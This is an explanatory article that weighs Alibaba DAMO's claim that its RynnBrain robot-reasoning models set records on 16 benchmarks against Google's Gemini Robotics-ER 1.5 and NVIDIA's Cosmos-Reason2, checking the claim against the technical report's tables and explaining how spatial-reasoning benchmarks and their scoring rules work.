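# RynnBrain's benchmark results against Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and Cosmos-Reason2

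## What Alibaba claimed and which models it compared

RynnBrain is a family of AI models for robots from DAMO Academy, the research institute of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The models take in images or video and written instructions, and output text that identifies objects, gives their locations, or describes the next step in a task. DAMO announced the family on 10 February 2026, with seven models that anyone can download. DAMO said that RynnBrain had set records on 16 public tests of robot perception and planning, and that it had outperformed Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2.

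That last claim is stronger in Chinese than in English. In *达摩院开源具身大脑基模RynnBrain,首次让机器人拥有时空记忆*, 勃潺 (2026) reported for the news site Huanqiu that RynnBrain had broken records on 16 leaderboards and had "超越" (surpassed) both rivals. Crystal Liu, writing in English for Alibaba's own news site Alizila, called RynnBrain's performance "competitive with" the same two models and claimed record results "across major benchmarks" without saying how many. A company can fairly call a model competitive if it wins some tests and loses others, but "surpassed" is harder to justify in that case. Neither writer explains the difference.

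The press mostly carried the stronger version. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils Robot ‘Brain,’ Raising Stakes in Embodied AI Race* (2026) relayed Alibaba's statement that RynnBrain outperforms rivals such as Google's model, with record results across 16 benchmarks. An AI-generated digest under the article shortened this to RynnBrain "outperforming Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 on 16 benchmarks", which is a stronger claim than DAMO made. Record results on 16 benchmarks show that RynnBrain beat Google's model on all of them only if someone tested Google's model on each one. Bloomberg's *Alibaba pushes into robotics AI with open-source ‘RynnBrain’* (2026) more cautiously wrote that the company "claimed" state-of-the-art results against the two models.

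*RynnBrain* (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the technical report that DAMO dated 17 February, includes a column of scores for NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 but none for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Its broadest claim, that RynnBrain surpasses all existing models of its kind, applies only "given comparable inference latency", meaning among models that take about as long to answer.

### What an embodied reasoning model does

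In *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, Kendra Byrne and Fei Xia of Google (2025) used the example of a household robot making coffee to demonstrate the model. They gave it a picture of a coffee maker and asked where the mug should go, then the pod. Next they asked for a path of eight points, starting at the lid's handle, to show how the handle should move to close the lid. Once the coffee was finished, they asked where to put the dirty mug.

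An embodied reasoning model interprets a robot's camera images and works out what the robot should do, but its output does not drive the motors. It is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video with text and answers in text. It can easily give a location as text, because a point in an image is just a pair of numbers.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, controls the robot's movement. It takes an image and a short instruction, such as "close the lid", and outputs a stream of numbers that represent robot actions. In Google's system the two kinds of model work in a loop. The embodied reasoning model breaks the request into steps and passes them to the VLA one at a time in plain language. After each step, it uses the camera images to check whether the step succeeded, then either goes on to the next one or changes the plan, for example if the pod has fallen on the floor before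 the lid is closed.

The choice of planning model can greatly affect how often a robot fails. For the technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google's robotics team ran eight long tasks on two types of robot, using the same VLA throughout and changing only the planning model. The failure rate was 44.5 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and 22 per cent with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Most of the improvement came from better plans, with planning failures falling from 25.5 to 9 per cent. Google was testing its own model, but the design is sensible, and the result explains why companies train separate models that plan but don't control the robot's motors.

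DAMO argued for the same division of labour on different grounds. According to 勃潺, VLAs struggle with unfamiliar situations because recordings of robots at work are scarce, while "brain" models, which start from broadly trained VLMs, cope better with novelty but lack memory and make physical mistakes. DAMO presents RynnBrain as the remedy. Its example is a robot that must interrupt one task for another, records when and where it stopped, and later resumes the first. In the coffee example, the robot would fetch a spoon on request and then return to the lid that is still open.

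Researchers measure such abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers and a rule for marking them. One question might show the coffee maker and ask where a gripper should hold the lid. An annotator has outlined the handle beforehand, and the model earns the mark if its point falls inside the outline. Other questions ask for a word, a number or a choice between options. Most benchmarks combine the marks into a score between 0 and 100.

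"State of the art" means the best score anyone has reported on a benchmark so far. Most benchmarks have no official body that checks scores, and a record covers only the models someone has tested. Google had made the same claim for its own model less than five months earlier. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, reported the highest combined score on 15 academic benchmarks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 and the previous Gemini Robotics-ER. DAMO's tests only partly overlap with Google's 15, so the two claims could both have been true when they were made.

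### RynnBrain

RynnBrain comes in three general-purpose sizes, named for their number of parameters, the values in a neural network that are adjusted during training. RynnBrain-2B has about two billion parameters and RynnBrain-8B about eight billion. Both are "dense" models, which use all their parameters in every calculation.

RynnBrain-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many smaller sub-networks, called "experts", and a routing step picks a few of them for each piece of text or image. The model stores 30 billion parameters but uses only about three billion at a time, called the active parameters (the "A3B" in its name). This makes it faster, since it does about as much calculation as a much smaller model, but the computer still has to hold all 30 billion parameters in memory. 勃潺 relayed DAMO's claim that three billion active parameters are enough to beat a 72-billion-parameter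 model, and that robots therefore move faster and more smoothly. The only model of that size in the comparison by Dang and colleagues is Pelican-VL.

DAMO built the RynnBrain models from general-purpose base models of matching sizes in Alibaba's own Qwen3-VL family. It trained them further on 19.89 million samples, which the launch text rounded up to more than 20 million.

Four further models bring the count to seven. Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain Nav 8B* (2026), a download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists each with the RynnBrain model it is based on. RynnBrain-CoP-8B alternates written reasoning with coordinates, so that each step can refer to a place in the picture. RynnBrain-Plan, in 8B and 30B-A3B versions, breaks jobs like the coffee into steps for a robot arm, and RynnBrain-Nav-8B follows directions through a building. Dang and colleagues also describe RynnBrain-VLA,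 which does output robot movements but is not among the seven. The same page dates the release of the weights, the trained parameters, to 2 February, eight days before the announcement.

RynnBrain takes text with single images, several camera views or video, and produces text that can contain points, boxes and paths. It writes every coordinate as a whole number from 0 to 1000, whatever the size of the picture. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, the middle has a horizontal coordinate of 500, and each unit covers about two pixels. Dang and colleagues chose this format because it turns measurement into a choice from a fixed list, so the model can pick a number the same way it picks a word and needs no separate component for geometry. For video, the answer also includes a frame number. If a robot needs to find a lid handle that is no longer in view, the model can tell it where and when the handle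 appeared.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 can use the same scale, but Byrne and Xia ask it for the vertical coordinate first, while RynnBrain's format puts the horizontal coordinate first. A program scoring both models would mark correct answers as wrong if it mixed up the two orders.

### Cosmos-Reason2

NVIDIA published Cosmos-Reason2 on GitHub on 19 December 2025, according to the release history in its *Cosmos Reason2 32B* (2026). At the CES trade show in January, NVIDIA presented 2B and 8B versions. DAMO used the 8B version for its comparison.

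NVIDIA's model description, *Cosmos Reason2 8B*, lists Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct as the base model and states that the architecture is unchanged. RynnBrain-8B has the same base, so Alibaba and NVIDIA each started with the same Alibaba model and trained it further in their own way. Any gap between the two scores must therefore come from the additional training or from how DAMO ran the tests, not from a larger network or a better starting point.

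NVIDIA lists robot planning as one of three uses for Cosmos-Reason2, along with analysing video streams from cities and factories, and sorting and labelling training data for other models. The model takes text with an image or a video and returns text. NVIDIA advises users to supply video at four frames per second, to match the training. It also recommends allowing at least 4,096 tokens (word fragments) for the response, because the model can reason at length before giving its final answer.

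Cosmos-Reason2 is an American company's open model, built on a Chinese one and released before RynnBrain. Anyone who agrees to share contact details can download its weights, and the licence permits commercial use. This does not fit well with Bloomberg's account, in which Chinese companies publish their models, American companies keep theirs proprietary, and open releases in robotics came mainly from universities before RynnBrain.

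The current download of Cosmos-Reason2 may differ from the model that DAMO ran, which matters to anyone repeating the test. NVIDIA's description now lists a batch of training data dated 10 March 2026, a month after RynnBrain's launch. The 32B version was released on 29 April and was not in the comparison.

### Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on 25 September 2025, which makes it the oldest of the three. Google has not released the model's weights. Developers use a preview version through the Gemini API, sending images and questions to Google's servers and receiving text back. Outside laboratories can test the model this way, but they cannot inspect it or keep a copy.

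Google is less specific than NVIDIA about its base model. Parada writes that Google built Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on "the core Gemini family" and fine-tuned it for its role, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes the base as "the latest generation of Gemini". Neither gives a version number. Byrne and Xia compare the model's speed with that of a model from Gemini Flash, Google's faster and cheaper line. Google's model therefore has no shared starting point with RynnBrain, as Cosmos-Reason2-8B has with RynnBrain-8B. If RynnBrain scores higher or lower than Google's model, the difference could come from the base, the size or the specialised training, and the scores alone are not enough to separate these causes.

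According to the specification in Google's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, the model accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens of text, images, video and audio, and outputs only text. It can also search the web and call other programs, including a VLA that can turn an instruction such as "close the lid" into movements of the robot's arm. Developers can set a thinking budget, which limits how many tokens the model may use to reason before it answers. Google's team found that scores on its 15 benchmarks rose with the budget, and rose more for questions about images and video than for pointing. Any reported score for this model should therefore include the budget.

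All three companies have since released newer models, which Alibaba's claim of 10 February does not cover. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (2026) dates from April and is based on Gemini 3.0 Flash. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) followed it with Gemini Robotics ER 2, based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. NVIDIA (2026) released a newer reasoning model, Cosmos3-Reasoner, on 31 May. The largest version of RynnBrain's successor, *RynnBrain 1.1*, has 122 billion parameters.

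## Which sixteen benchmarks are meant and how they are scored

DAMO does not appear to have published a list of the 16 benchmarks. 勃潺 names only the kinds of ability they cover: perceiving surroundings and reasoning about objects, answering questions about first-person video, spatial reasoning, predicting movement paths, "and so on". Alibaba Cloud's English announcement, *Alibaba Unveiled Open Sourced Embodied Foundation Model for Robotics*, gives only the broad areas of cognition, localisation and visual understanding. On their project page, Dang and colleagues show four pictures of results, for the two smaller models, the 30B model, planning and navigation. Alibaba DAMO Academy's download page also shows its main results as a picture. The text of neither page identifies 16 benchmarks.

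The technical report came out a week after the launch, and its two main tables cover 20 embodied benchmarks, not 16, plus eight tests of general image and video understanding. Other research groups built 14 of the 20. The other six are parts of RynnBrain-Bench, which DAMO built and released with the models. In a separate chapter, Dang and colleagues test a navigation model on two more public benchmarks, R2R-CE and RxR-CE, which together with the 14 make 16.

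The sixteen benchmarks seem to exclude RynnBrain-Bench, though this is an inference. 勃潺 describes the sixteen as open-source leaderboards and introduces RynnBrain-Bench separately, as a new benchmark that fills a gap. Claiming a record also suggests that there were earlier scores to beat, and a new benchmark would have none.

There is also evidence against it. 勃潺 treats navigation as something DAMO can quickly train RynnBrain to do, not as one of the abilities behind the records, and Alibaba Cloud leaves navigation out of its three areas. The navigation scores belong to RynnBrain-Nav-8B, which had extra training just for navigation. Most seriously, RynnBrain does not have the best score on at least one of the 14 other public tests, even in DAMO's own tables.

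### Counting the wins

Sixteen may be the number of benchmarks RynnBrain won, rather than the number it was tested on. The count below checks this against the tables in the technical report. RynnBrain "leads" a benchmark if its score is better than every rival's. The table of smaller models includes both RynnBrain-2B and RynnBrain-8B, and the count uses the better score of the two, though RynnBrain-8B alone would give the same totals. "Robot models" are models trained specifically for embodied tasks.

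| RynnBrain compared with | Leads | Ties | Behind | Leads on the 14 public tests | Leads on DAMO's 6 tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smaller models, all rivals | 17 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| Smaller models, robot models only | 18 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Larger models, all rivals | 9 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Larger models, open models only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Larger models, robot models only | 17 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 6 |

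Among the smaller models, RynnBrain ties with MiMo-Embodied on ERQA and is behind on EgoTextVQA and QAEgo4D. The larger RynnBrain-30B-A3B faces harder competition, because its table includes three closed general-purpose models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is behind on ten tests, and Gemini 3 Pro has the best score on six of them. (Gemini 3 Pro is not the Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 named in the launch claim.)

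No count of outright wins comes to 16. Against the larger open models, RynnBrain leads on 15 tests and ties on one, which makes 16 if the tie is included. But the tie is with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the base model that DAMO started from, and is not a new record. This count also reaches 16 only if all six of DAMO's own tests are included, and it leaves out closed models, although the launch claim includes a closed Google model among those that RynnBrain surpassed.

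Other combinations of results also add up to 16. For example, RynnBrain leads the smaller models on 11 public embodied tests and three general vision tests, and RynnBrain-Nav has the highest success rate on two navigation tests. These total 16, even though general vision tests are not embodied benchmarks. With this many rows to choose from, a total of 16 is weak evidence that a particular set of benchmarks is the one meant.

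The 14-plus-two reading fits one version of the announcement quite well. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba (阿里巴巴) DAMO Academy Releases RynnBrain Embodied AI Model*, wrote that "in 16 open-source embodied AI benchmarks", RynnBrain achieved leading results across multiple tasks. A model could match that description by leading on many of the 16 tests. But 勃潺 reported records on all 16, and the technical report does not support that for these tests. RynnBrain leads on 11 of the 14 public tests among smaller models and on five of the 14 among larger ones. DAMO may have had a narrower set of rivals in mind, or different figures a week earlier, but outsiders cannot tell without a list.

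A win count also hides how small some of the wins are. ERQA has 400 questions, so each is worth a quarter of a point. RynnBrain-30B-A3B scored 46.3 and RoboBrain 2.0 scored 46.0, a difference of one question.

### The sixteen candidates

The table below lists the 14 public embodied benchmarks and the two navigation benchmarks, with the usual scoring rule for each in the last column. Dang and colleagues give scoring rules for RynnBrain-Bench and the navigation tests in their evaluation chapter, but not for the other 14, so DAMO's exact settings for those could differ from the table.

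| Benchmark | Ability tested | Input | Form of answer | Usual scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Judging sizes, distances and room layout | Indoor video | Option or number | Accuracy; mean relative accuracy |
| MMSI | Combining several views | Several images | Option | Accuracy |
| ERQA | Mixed reasoning for robots | One or more images | Option | Accuracy |
| RoboSpatial | Judging where things are and where they fit | Image | Yes or no; points | Accuracy; points inside a region |
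| EgoTaskQA | Understanding people's actions | First-person video | Short answer | Accuracy |
| EgoTextVQA (indoor) | Reading and using text in a scene | First-person video | Free text | Grading by a language model |
| Open-X VQA | Understanding robot-arm scenes | Robot camera images | Option | Accuracy |
| QAEgo4D | Remembering earlier events | First-person video | Free text or option | Depends on the version |
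| MindCube | Imagining a scene from other viewpoints | Several images | Option | Accuracy |
| RefSpatial-Bench | Finding a described object or free space | Image | Points | Points inside a region |
| ShareRobot-Affordance | Finding where to take hold of an object | Image | Box | Overlap of boxes |
| ShareRobot-Trajectory | Predicting a movement | Image | Path of points | Discrete Fréchet distance |
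| Cornell-Grasp | Placing a gripper on an object | Image | Tilted rectangle | Overlap and angle |
| VMRD-Grasp | Placing a gripper on an object in clutter | Image | Tilted rectangle | Overlap and angle |
| R2R-CE | Following directions through a building | Simulated camera views | Moves | Success rate and path measures |
| RxR-CE | Following longer, more detailed directions | Simulated camera views | Moves | Success rate and path measures |

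Some benchmarks combine two scoring rules in one score. *RynnBrain 1.1*, DAMO's report on the successor model, gives separate scores for the parts of RoboSpatial. RynnBrain-8B scores 80.0 on the questions and 60.1 on the pointing, which combine to give the 73.1 in the original report. A model that points badly can therefore still get a respectable total if it answers well in words.

### Options and numbers

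Accuracy is the percentage of questions a model gets right. For multiple-choice questions, it needs to be compared with the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is about 25% with four options and about 50% for yes-or-no questions.

A model that scores 40 on a four-option test is 15 points above the 25 expected from guessing, which is a fifth of the 75 points between guessing and a perfect score. On a yes-or-no test, the same 40 would be below the 50 expected from guessing.

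A model can score below chance because it consistently favors wrong options or because the marking program could not read its replies. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, for example, scores 21.1 on MMSI, where every question has four options and random guessing would average 25. The score alone does not distinguish the two explanations.

Questions about distances and sizes need a different rule, because almost no estimate is exactly right. VSI-Bench and the numerical questions in RynnBrain-Spatial, one of DAMO's six tests, use mean relative accuracy (MRA). MRA divides the model's error by the true value and compares the result with ten tolerances, from 50 per cent down to 5 per cent in steps of five percentage points. The model earns a tenth of a mark for each tolerance larger than this relative error.

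Suppose the coffee maker is 4.0 metres from the door and the model answers 3.5. The error is 0.5 metres, or 12.5 per cent of the true distance. That is within eight of the ten tolerances, those from 50 down to 15 per cent, but outside those of 10 and 5 per cent, so the answer scores 0.8. An answer of 1.9 metres would score zero because it is off by more than half the true distance.

Because the errors are relative, being 5 centimetres out on the width of a mug can lower the score as much as being a metre out on the length of a room. There is also no fixed chance level. A model that always answered 3.0 metres, whatever the video showed, would score 0.5 on the question about the coffee maker, because its error would be exactly 25 per cent, which passes five of the tolerances. Models can gain some marks simply by answering with typical sizes for rooms and furniture.

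### Boxes, points and grasps

When a model answers with a box, scoring compares it with a box an annotator drew. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose the correct box around a mug is 100 units wide and 100 high. If the model draws a box of the same size but 30 units too far to the right, the two boxes share 7,000 square units and together cover 13,000, so the IoU is 0.54. If the model's box is 40 units too far, the shared area falls to 6,000, the total grows to 14,000, and the IoU is 0.43.

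Under Acc@0.5, a prediction counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, so the box that is 30 units out passes and the one that is 40 units out fails. Errors in two directions combine, so a box 20 units too far right and 20 too low also fails, with an IoU of 0.47. The rule is much stricter for small objects. For a mug 50 units across, a sideways error of 30 units would reduce the IoU to 0.25.

Dang and colleagues score RynnBrain-Grounding with Acc@0.5. ShareRobot-Affordance scores also depend on how well boxes overlap, but researchers commonly report average precision, which combines results over many predictions, so a score of 44.7 there does not necessarily mean that 44.7 per cent of the boxes met the 0.5 overlap threshold.

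When a model answers with points, its score is the share of them that fall inside the region an annotator outlined. If the region is the free space beside a coffee maker and four of the model's five points fall inside it, the model scores 0.8. A point outside the region gets no credit, however close it is. RefSpatial-Bench, the pointing part of RoboSpatial and DAMO's own RynnBrain-Area all use this method.

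The score does not measure how much of the region the points cover. A model that gives one point in the middle gets full marks, while a model that covers the whole region but puts some points outside it loses marks. The score therefore suits tasks like putting down a mug, where one good point is enough, better than tasks like wiping a table, where it is not.

In four of the six parts of RynnBrain-Bench, the model must choose a video frame and a location within it. If the annotators marked no correct answer in that frame, the model scores zero, whatever coordinates it gives. These four parts therefore test both whether the model remembers when something appeared and whether it can locate it.

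Cornell-Grasp and VMRD-Grasp use a tilted rectangle to show where and at what angle a two-fingered gripper should close. Under the usual rule, a prediction is correct if its IoU with a reference rectangle is above 0.25 and its angle is within 30 degrees of that rectangle's. The overlap threshold is lower than for ordinary boxes.

*RynnBrain 1.1*, a later DAMO paper, criticises this kind of scoring because an object usually has several good grasps, so comparing a prediction with a single reference rectangle can penalise one that would work just as well. For instance, a robot could pick up a mug by the rim when the annotator had marked the handle. The size of the rectangle also depends on the gripper and on the annotators' conventions. In its newer model, DAMO replaced the rectangles with a contact point and an angle. Low grasp scores may therefore understate how often a robot would succeed,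 although a rectangle that matches the reference does not guarantee success.

### Movement paths

ShareRobot-Trajectory uses the discrete Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two paths are when both are followed in order. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and each can wait or move to its next point but not go back, the distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish.

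Suppose the correct path for closing the coffee maker's lid has three points, written as fractions of the picture's width and height: (0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5). The model predicts (0.2, 0.6), (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The best pairing matches the points in order, giving gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The distance is the largest gap, 0.3, so the smaller errors at the two ends do not make up for the error in the middle.

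The distance also depends on the order of the points. If the model gave the same three points backwards, its path would look identical when drawn on the picture, but the person and the dog would start on opposite sides, and the distance would roughly double to 0.61. This increase is desirable because a robot that moved its gripper along the reversed path would be trying to open the lid.

Lower is better here, unlike in every other row of the main tables, so RynnBrain-8B's 0.35 beats Cosmos-Reason2's 0.36. DAMO's own path test, RynnBrain-Trajectory, starts from the same distance but turns it into a score where higher is better. Dang and colleagues place 15 evenly spaced points along each path, then apply an exponential formula that gives 1 for a perfect match and falls as the distance grows. With a decay constant of 1, the example's distance of 0.3 would become 0.74, or 74 out of 100. They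 do not give the constant, so readers cannot convert scores between the two benchmarks.

*PhysBrain 1.5*, a report on another model for robots, scores ShareRobot-Trajectory as 100 minus a normalised root-mean-square error, so higher is better. This error combines the gaps at all the points instead of taking the largest. For the path with gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, it would be 0.19 before normalising, against a Fréchet distance of 0.3. The two reports' scores on this benchmark are therefore not comparable.

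### Answers graded by a language model

Researchers often score free-text answers with another language model, which is given the question, the reference answer and the reply. Exact matching would reject correct answers that are worded differently. For example, if the reference answer is "next to the sink" and a model writes "on the counter, left of the sink", a person would probably accept it.

Dang and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade answers in RynnBrain-Object and answers to the RynnBrain-Spatial questions that need an answer in words. GPT-4o marks answers to some questions as right or wrong, and for others it can give partial credit in steps of 0.2. If the correct description of a mug is "white ceramic" and the model answers "white plastic", it might get 0.4 or 0.6, depending on how GPT-4o weighs colour against material.

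EgoTextVQA is usually scored in a similar way but produces two figures. RynnBrain-8B's result of 31.6/2.28 means that the grader accepted 31.6% of its answers and that its average mark was 2.28 on a scale from 0 to 5. The average mark includes some credit for close answers.

This kind of grading handles different wordings well, but the scores also depend on the grader. A stricter model, or the same model with different instructions, could give the same answers a lower score. A gap of two or three points between results from different laboratories may therefore come from the graders rather than the models being tested.

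## Spatial reasoning benchmarks

Five of the 14 public embodied benchmarks in DAMO's main tables test how well a model understands the layout of a scene. In VSI-Bench, the model estimates sizes and distances in a room from a video, and in MMSI-Bench, it combines information from several photographs. MindCube tests reasoning about things that aren't visible from a given viewpoint. RoboSpatial covers the relations between objects and the free space around them, which a robot needs to know before it puts anything down. ERQA mixes spatial questions with others about actions and tasks.

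In tests by Dang and colleagues, RynnBrain-8B beat Cosmos-Reason2-8B on all five benchmarks, by margins ranging from 17.3 points on VSI-Bench to just 0.8 on ERQA. The last column shows Qwen3-VL-8B, the base model for both. All five Cosmos-Reason2 scores are DAMO's own reproductions.

| Benchmark | RynnBrain-8B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Difference | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VSI-Bench | 71.0 | 53.7 | 17.3 | 60.3 |
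| MMSI-Bench | 39.6 | 31.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 |
| MindCube | 56.6 | 43.9 | 12.7 | 36.0 |
| RoboSpatial | 73.1 | 59.0 | 14.1 | 58.2 |
| ERQA | 46.8 | 46.0 | 0.8 | 44.8 |

### VSI-Bench: measuring a room from video

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, presented VSI-Bench as a test of whether a model can remember a room's layout after watching a video of it. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions. The team, from New York University, Yale and Stanford, took 288 videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories from three public collections, ScanNet, ScanNet++ and ARKitScenes. The collections also contain 3D scans of the same spaces, with the position and size of the objects in them, so a program could work out the correct answers and fill in question templates. People wrote only the route-planning questions.

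Three of the eight tasks require measuring the size of an object, the size of a room, or the distance between two objects. Four are about layout, such as counting the chairs or filling in the missing turns on a route from the bed to the toilet. The eighth requires identifying the order in which objects first appear in the video.

One question about an apartment is how far the kettle is from the suitcase, measured between their closest points (1.8 metres). The model has to recognise both objects, place them in the same room even if they never appear in the same frame, and use something of known size to set the scale. An answer of 1.5 metres would be 17 per cent too short and score 0.7 out of 1 under mean relative accuracy.

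Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model in the original tests, answered a similar question by counting about seven floor planks between the table and the sofa and assuming that each was half a metre wide, which gave 3.5 metres. Real floorboards are much narrower. In another case the camera panned right from a bed to a window, and the model answered that a person would have to turn right to face the window, but someone walking in from the door would have to turn left. Yang and colleagues reviewed 163 of the model's wrong answers by hand and attributed about 71 per cent to spatial reasoning and far fewer to failures to recognise objects.

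People averaged 79 on a sample of 400 questions, with unlimited time and viewings. They scored between 94 and 100 on the layout and order tasks but much lower on measurement, because few people can tell by eye whether a room is 45 or 54 square metres. A model could therefore come close to the human average by estimating sizes well, while still making left-right mistakes that hardly any person would.

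Guessing is harder to define here than on an ordinary multiple-choice test, so for the numerical tasks, the researchers calculated what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Seven of the 12 open models in the original tests scored lower on the whole benchmark than this kind of fixed answering would. GPT-4o scored 34.0 with the video and 14.5 without it, so the video matters. But general knowledge helps on some tasks. Models that saw no video still beat the fixed answer on object size because their training had given them typical dimensions, such as roughly how long a sofa is. LongVILA-8B scored 47.5 on counting largely because it kept answering "2".

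RynnBrain-8B scores 71.0, well above all of these results and 10.7 points above its base model. Cosmos-Reason2-8B scores 6.6 points below the same base model. NVIDIA's extra training may have made the model worse at this task, but different test settings could also explain the gap, since the Qwen3-VL score has no asterisk and presumably comes from another team's test.

### MMSI-Bench: combining several photographs

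MMSI-Bench gives the model a few separate photographs, usually two and at most ten, so it can't follow the camera's movement as it could in a video. Six researchers in 3D vision spent more than 300 hours looking through over 120,000 images and writing 1,000 questions, each with four options (Yang, Xu and colleagues, *MMSI-Bench*, 2025). The pictures come from indoor scans, self-driving cars, robots at work and first-person video of everyday life.

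The writers used no templates. Three other people then checked every question and removed those that a model could answer from one picture or from common sense. Of the eleven question categories, six cover the relative positions of the camera, objects and regions such as a kitchen, two cover measurement and appearance, two cover movement, and one requires several steps.

A question in this style might use two photographs of a kitchen taken from the same spot. In the first, a coffee maker is in the middle and a fridge is at the right edge. In the second, the fridge is at the left edge and a window is in the middle. Where was the coffee maker relative to the camera in the second photograph? The fridge shifted from right to left across the frame, so the camera turned right, and the coffee maker was outside the picture to the left.

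A model can fail at any step. It might miss the fridge, see two fridges instead of one, or get the turn right and then mix up left and right. Yang and colleagues compared several models' reasoning with explanations written by people and found that the models most often failed at matching the pictures and rebuilding the scene from them. Models were also sometimes right by luck. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose the correct option 30.7 per cent of the time, but its reasoning was sound in only 21.5 per cent of cases. The 21.5 per cent figure is approximate because an automated check judged the reasoning, and in a test it identified the type of error correctly about 78 per cent of the time.

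RynnBrain-8B scored 39.6, which is good for its size given that GPT-5, the best model in the original tests, scored 41.9. Random guessing would score 25, so RynnBrain-8B was 14.6 points above guessing, compared with 6.3 for Cosmos-Reason2-8B. Both models still got most of the questions wrong, while people scored 97.

### MindCube: imagining what is out of view

MindCube also uses sets of photographs, but it focuses on objects that are not visible from the position in the question. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 3,268 images in 976 groups for *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*. Some came from public collections, including ARKitScenes, and the team took others. Annotators recorded the spatial relationships between objects, and a program turned their notes into 21,154 questions.

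The photographs follow three patterns. In "Rotation", the camera turns on the spot. In "Around", it moves to the side of a group of objects, so that the nearer ones block the view of the others. In "Among", it circles a central object, and each picture shows that object against a different part of the surroundings.

One "Among" question gives four photographs of a shoe, taken from the front, left, back and right, and the task is to identify what is behind a person standing at the third viewpoint. The third photograph was taken from the back of the shoe and can't show what is behind the camera, but the front photograph can because it was taken facing the opposite direction. The correct answer is a white wood rack. GPT-4o chose a washing machine visible in the third photograph because it had identified what was behind the shoe instead of what was behind the viewer.

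Five human annotators averaged 94.55 per cent on MindCube-Tiny, a 1,050-question subset of the benchmark, where GPT-4o scored 36.54. Random guessing would score 32.35 per cent on the full benchmark, which is above 25 because some questions have only two options. Qwen3-VL-8B, at 36.0, is about 4 points above guessing, Cosmos-Reason2-8B is about 12 above, and RynnBrain-8B is 24 above.

"MindCube" can refer to either the full set or the Tiny subset. *SATURN* (2026), a paper about spatial reasoning from several perspectives, uses Tiny but calls it MindCube, and Dang and colleagues also use the plain name. The choice matters because "Among" questions make up 86 per cent of the full set but only 57 per cent of Tiny. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 93.33 on Rotation, 34.17 on Among and 41.63 on Around. Those scores average 37.9 when weighted by the full set's proportions and 47.2 when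 weighted by Tiny's, so small differences between MindCube scores from different papers mean very little.

Specialised training can also raise the score quickly. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has fewer than half as many parameters as RynnBrain-8B, to write out a map of the scene before reasoning about it. Its accuracy on Tiny rose from 37.8 to 57.8 per cent, then to 61.3 per cent after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

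### RoboSpatial: relations and free space

*RoboSpatial* (2024), by Chan Hee Song, Valts Blukis and colleagues, provides training data and two test sets, RoboSpatial-Val and RoboSpatial-Home, for spatial reasoning in robots. For example, a robot holding a mug needs to know where the coffee maker is, which way it faces and whether there is room next to it. The project uses indoor scans from the Matterport collection, and several people supplied photographs for the Home set. A program generates the training examples, and the team also tested its trained models on real robots.

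Phrases like "in front of" depend on the point of view the speaker has in mind, and RoboSpatial tests whether a model can identify it. For example, a coffee maker might face the left side of the picture, with a mug between it and the camera. The mug is in front of the coffee maker from the camera's point of view, but beside it from the coffee maker's. A yes-or-no question might ask whether the mug is in front of the coffee maker from the coffee maker's point of view, and the answer would be no. A pointing question might ask for free space in front of the coffee maker from the same point of view, which would be to its left in the picture.

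The breakdown of the RoboSpatial total in *RynnBrain 1.1* shows where RynnBrain-8B's lead over NVIDIA's model comes from:

| Model | Yes-or-no questions | Pointing | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RynnBrain-8B | 80.0 | 60.1 | 73.1 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 76.3 | 24.6 | 59.0 |

RynnBrain-8B leads by only 3.7 points on the questions but by 35.5 on pointing. Its combined score implies that pointing counts for about 35 per cent of the total, so most of the 14.1-point overall lead comes from the smaller part of the test. The two models are almost equally good at answering whether a mug is in front of the machine, but RynnBrain-8B is much better at showing where the mug should go, which a robot needs to know to act.

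Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but would rarely hit a small region in a picture, so its combined score would be around 33 or slightly more. This makes a total of 59.0 less impressive than it looks.

### ERQA: mixed reasoning for robots

Google's robotics team introduced ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering) in *Gemini Robotics* (2025). It has 400 multiple-choice questions of seven types: spatial reasoning, trajectories, actions, object states, pointing, comparing several views, and task understanding. The team found it the hardest of the three benchmarks it used to compare its models with rivals.

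People wrote all 400 ERQA questions, which use images of real indoor and outdoor scenes. Yang and colleagues report in the MMSI-Bench paper that only 113 of them use more than one image. They also list ERQA among the benchmarks with no published human score, so nobody can say exactly how far a model is from human performance on it. Random guessing would get about a quarter of any four-option questions right.

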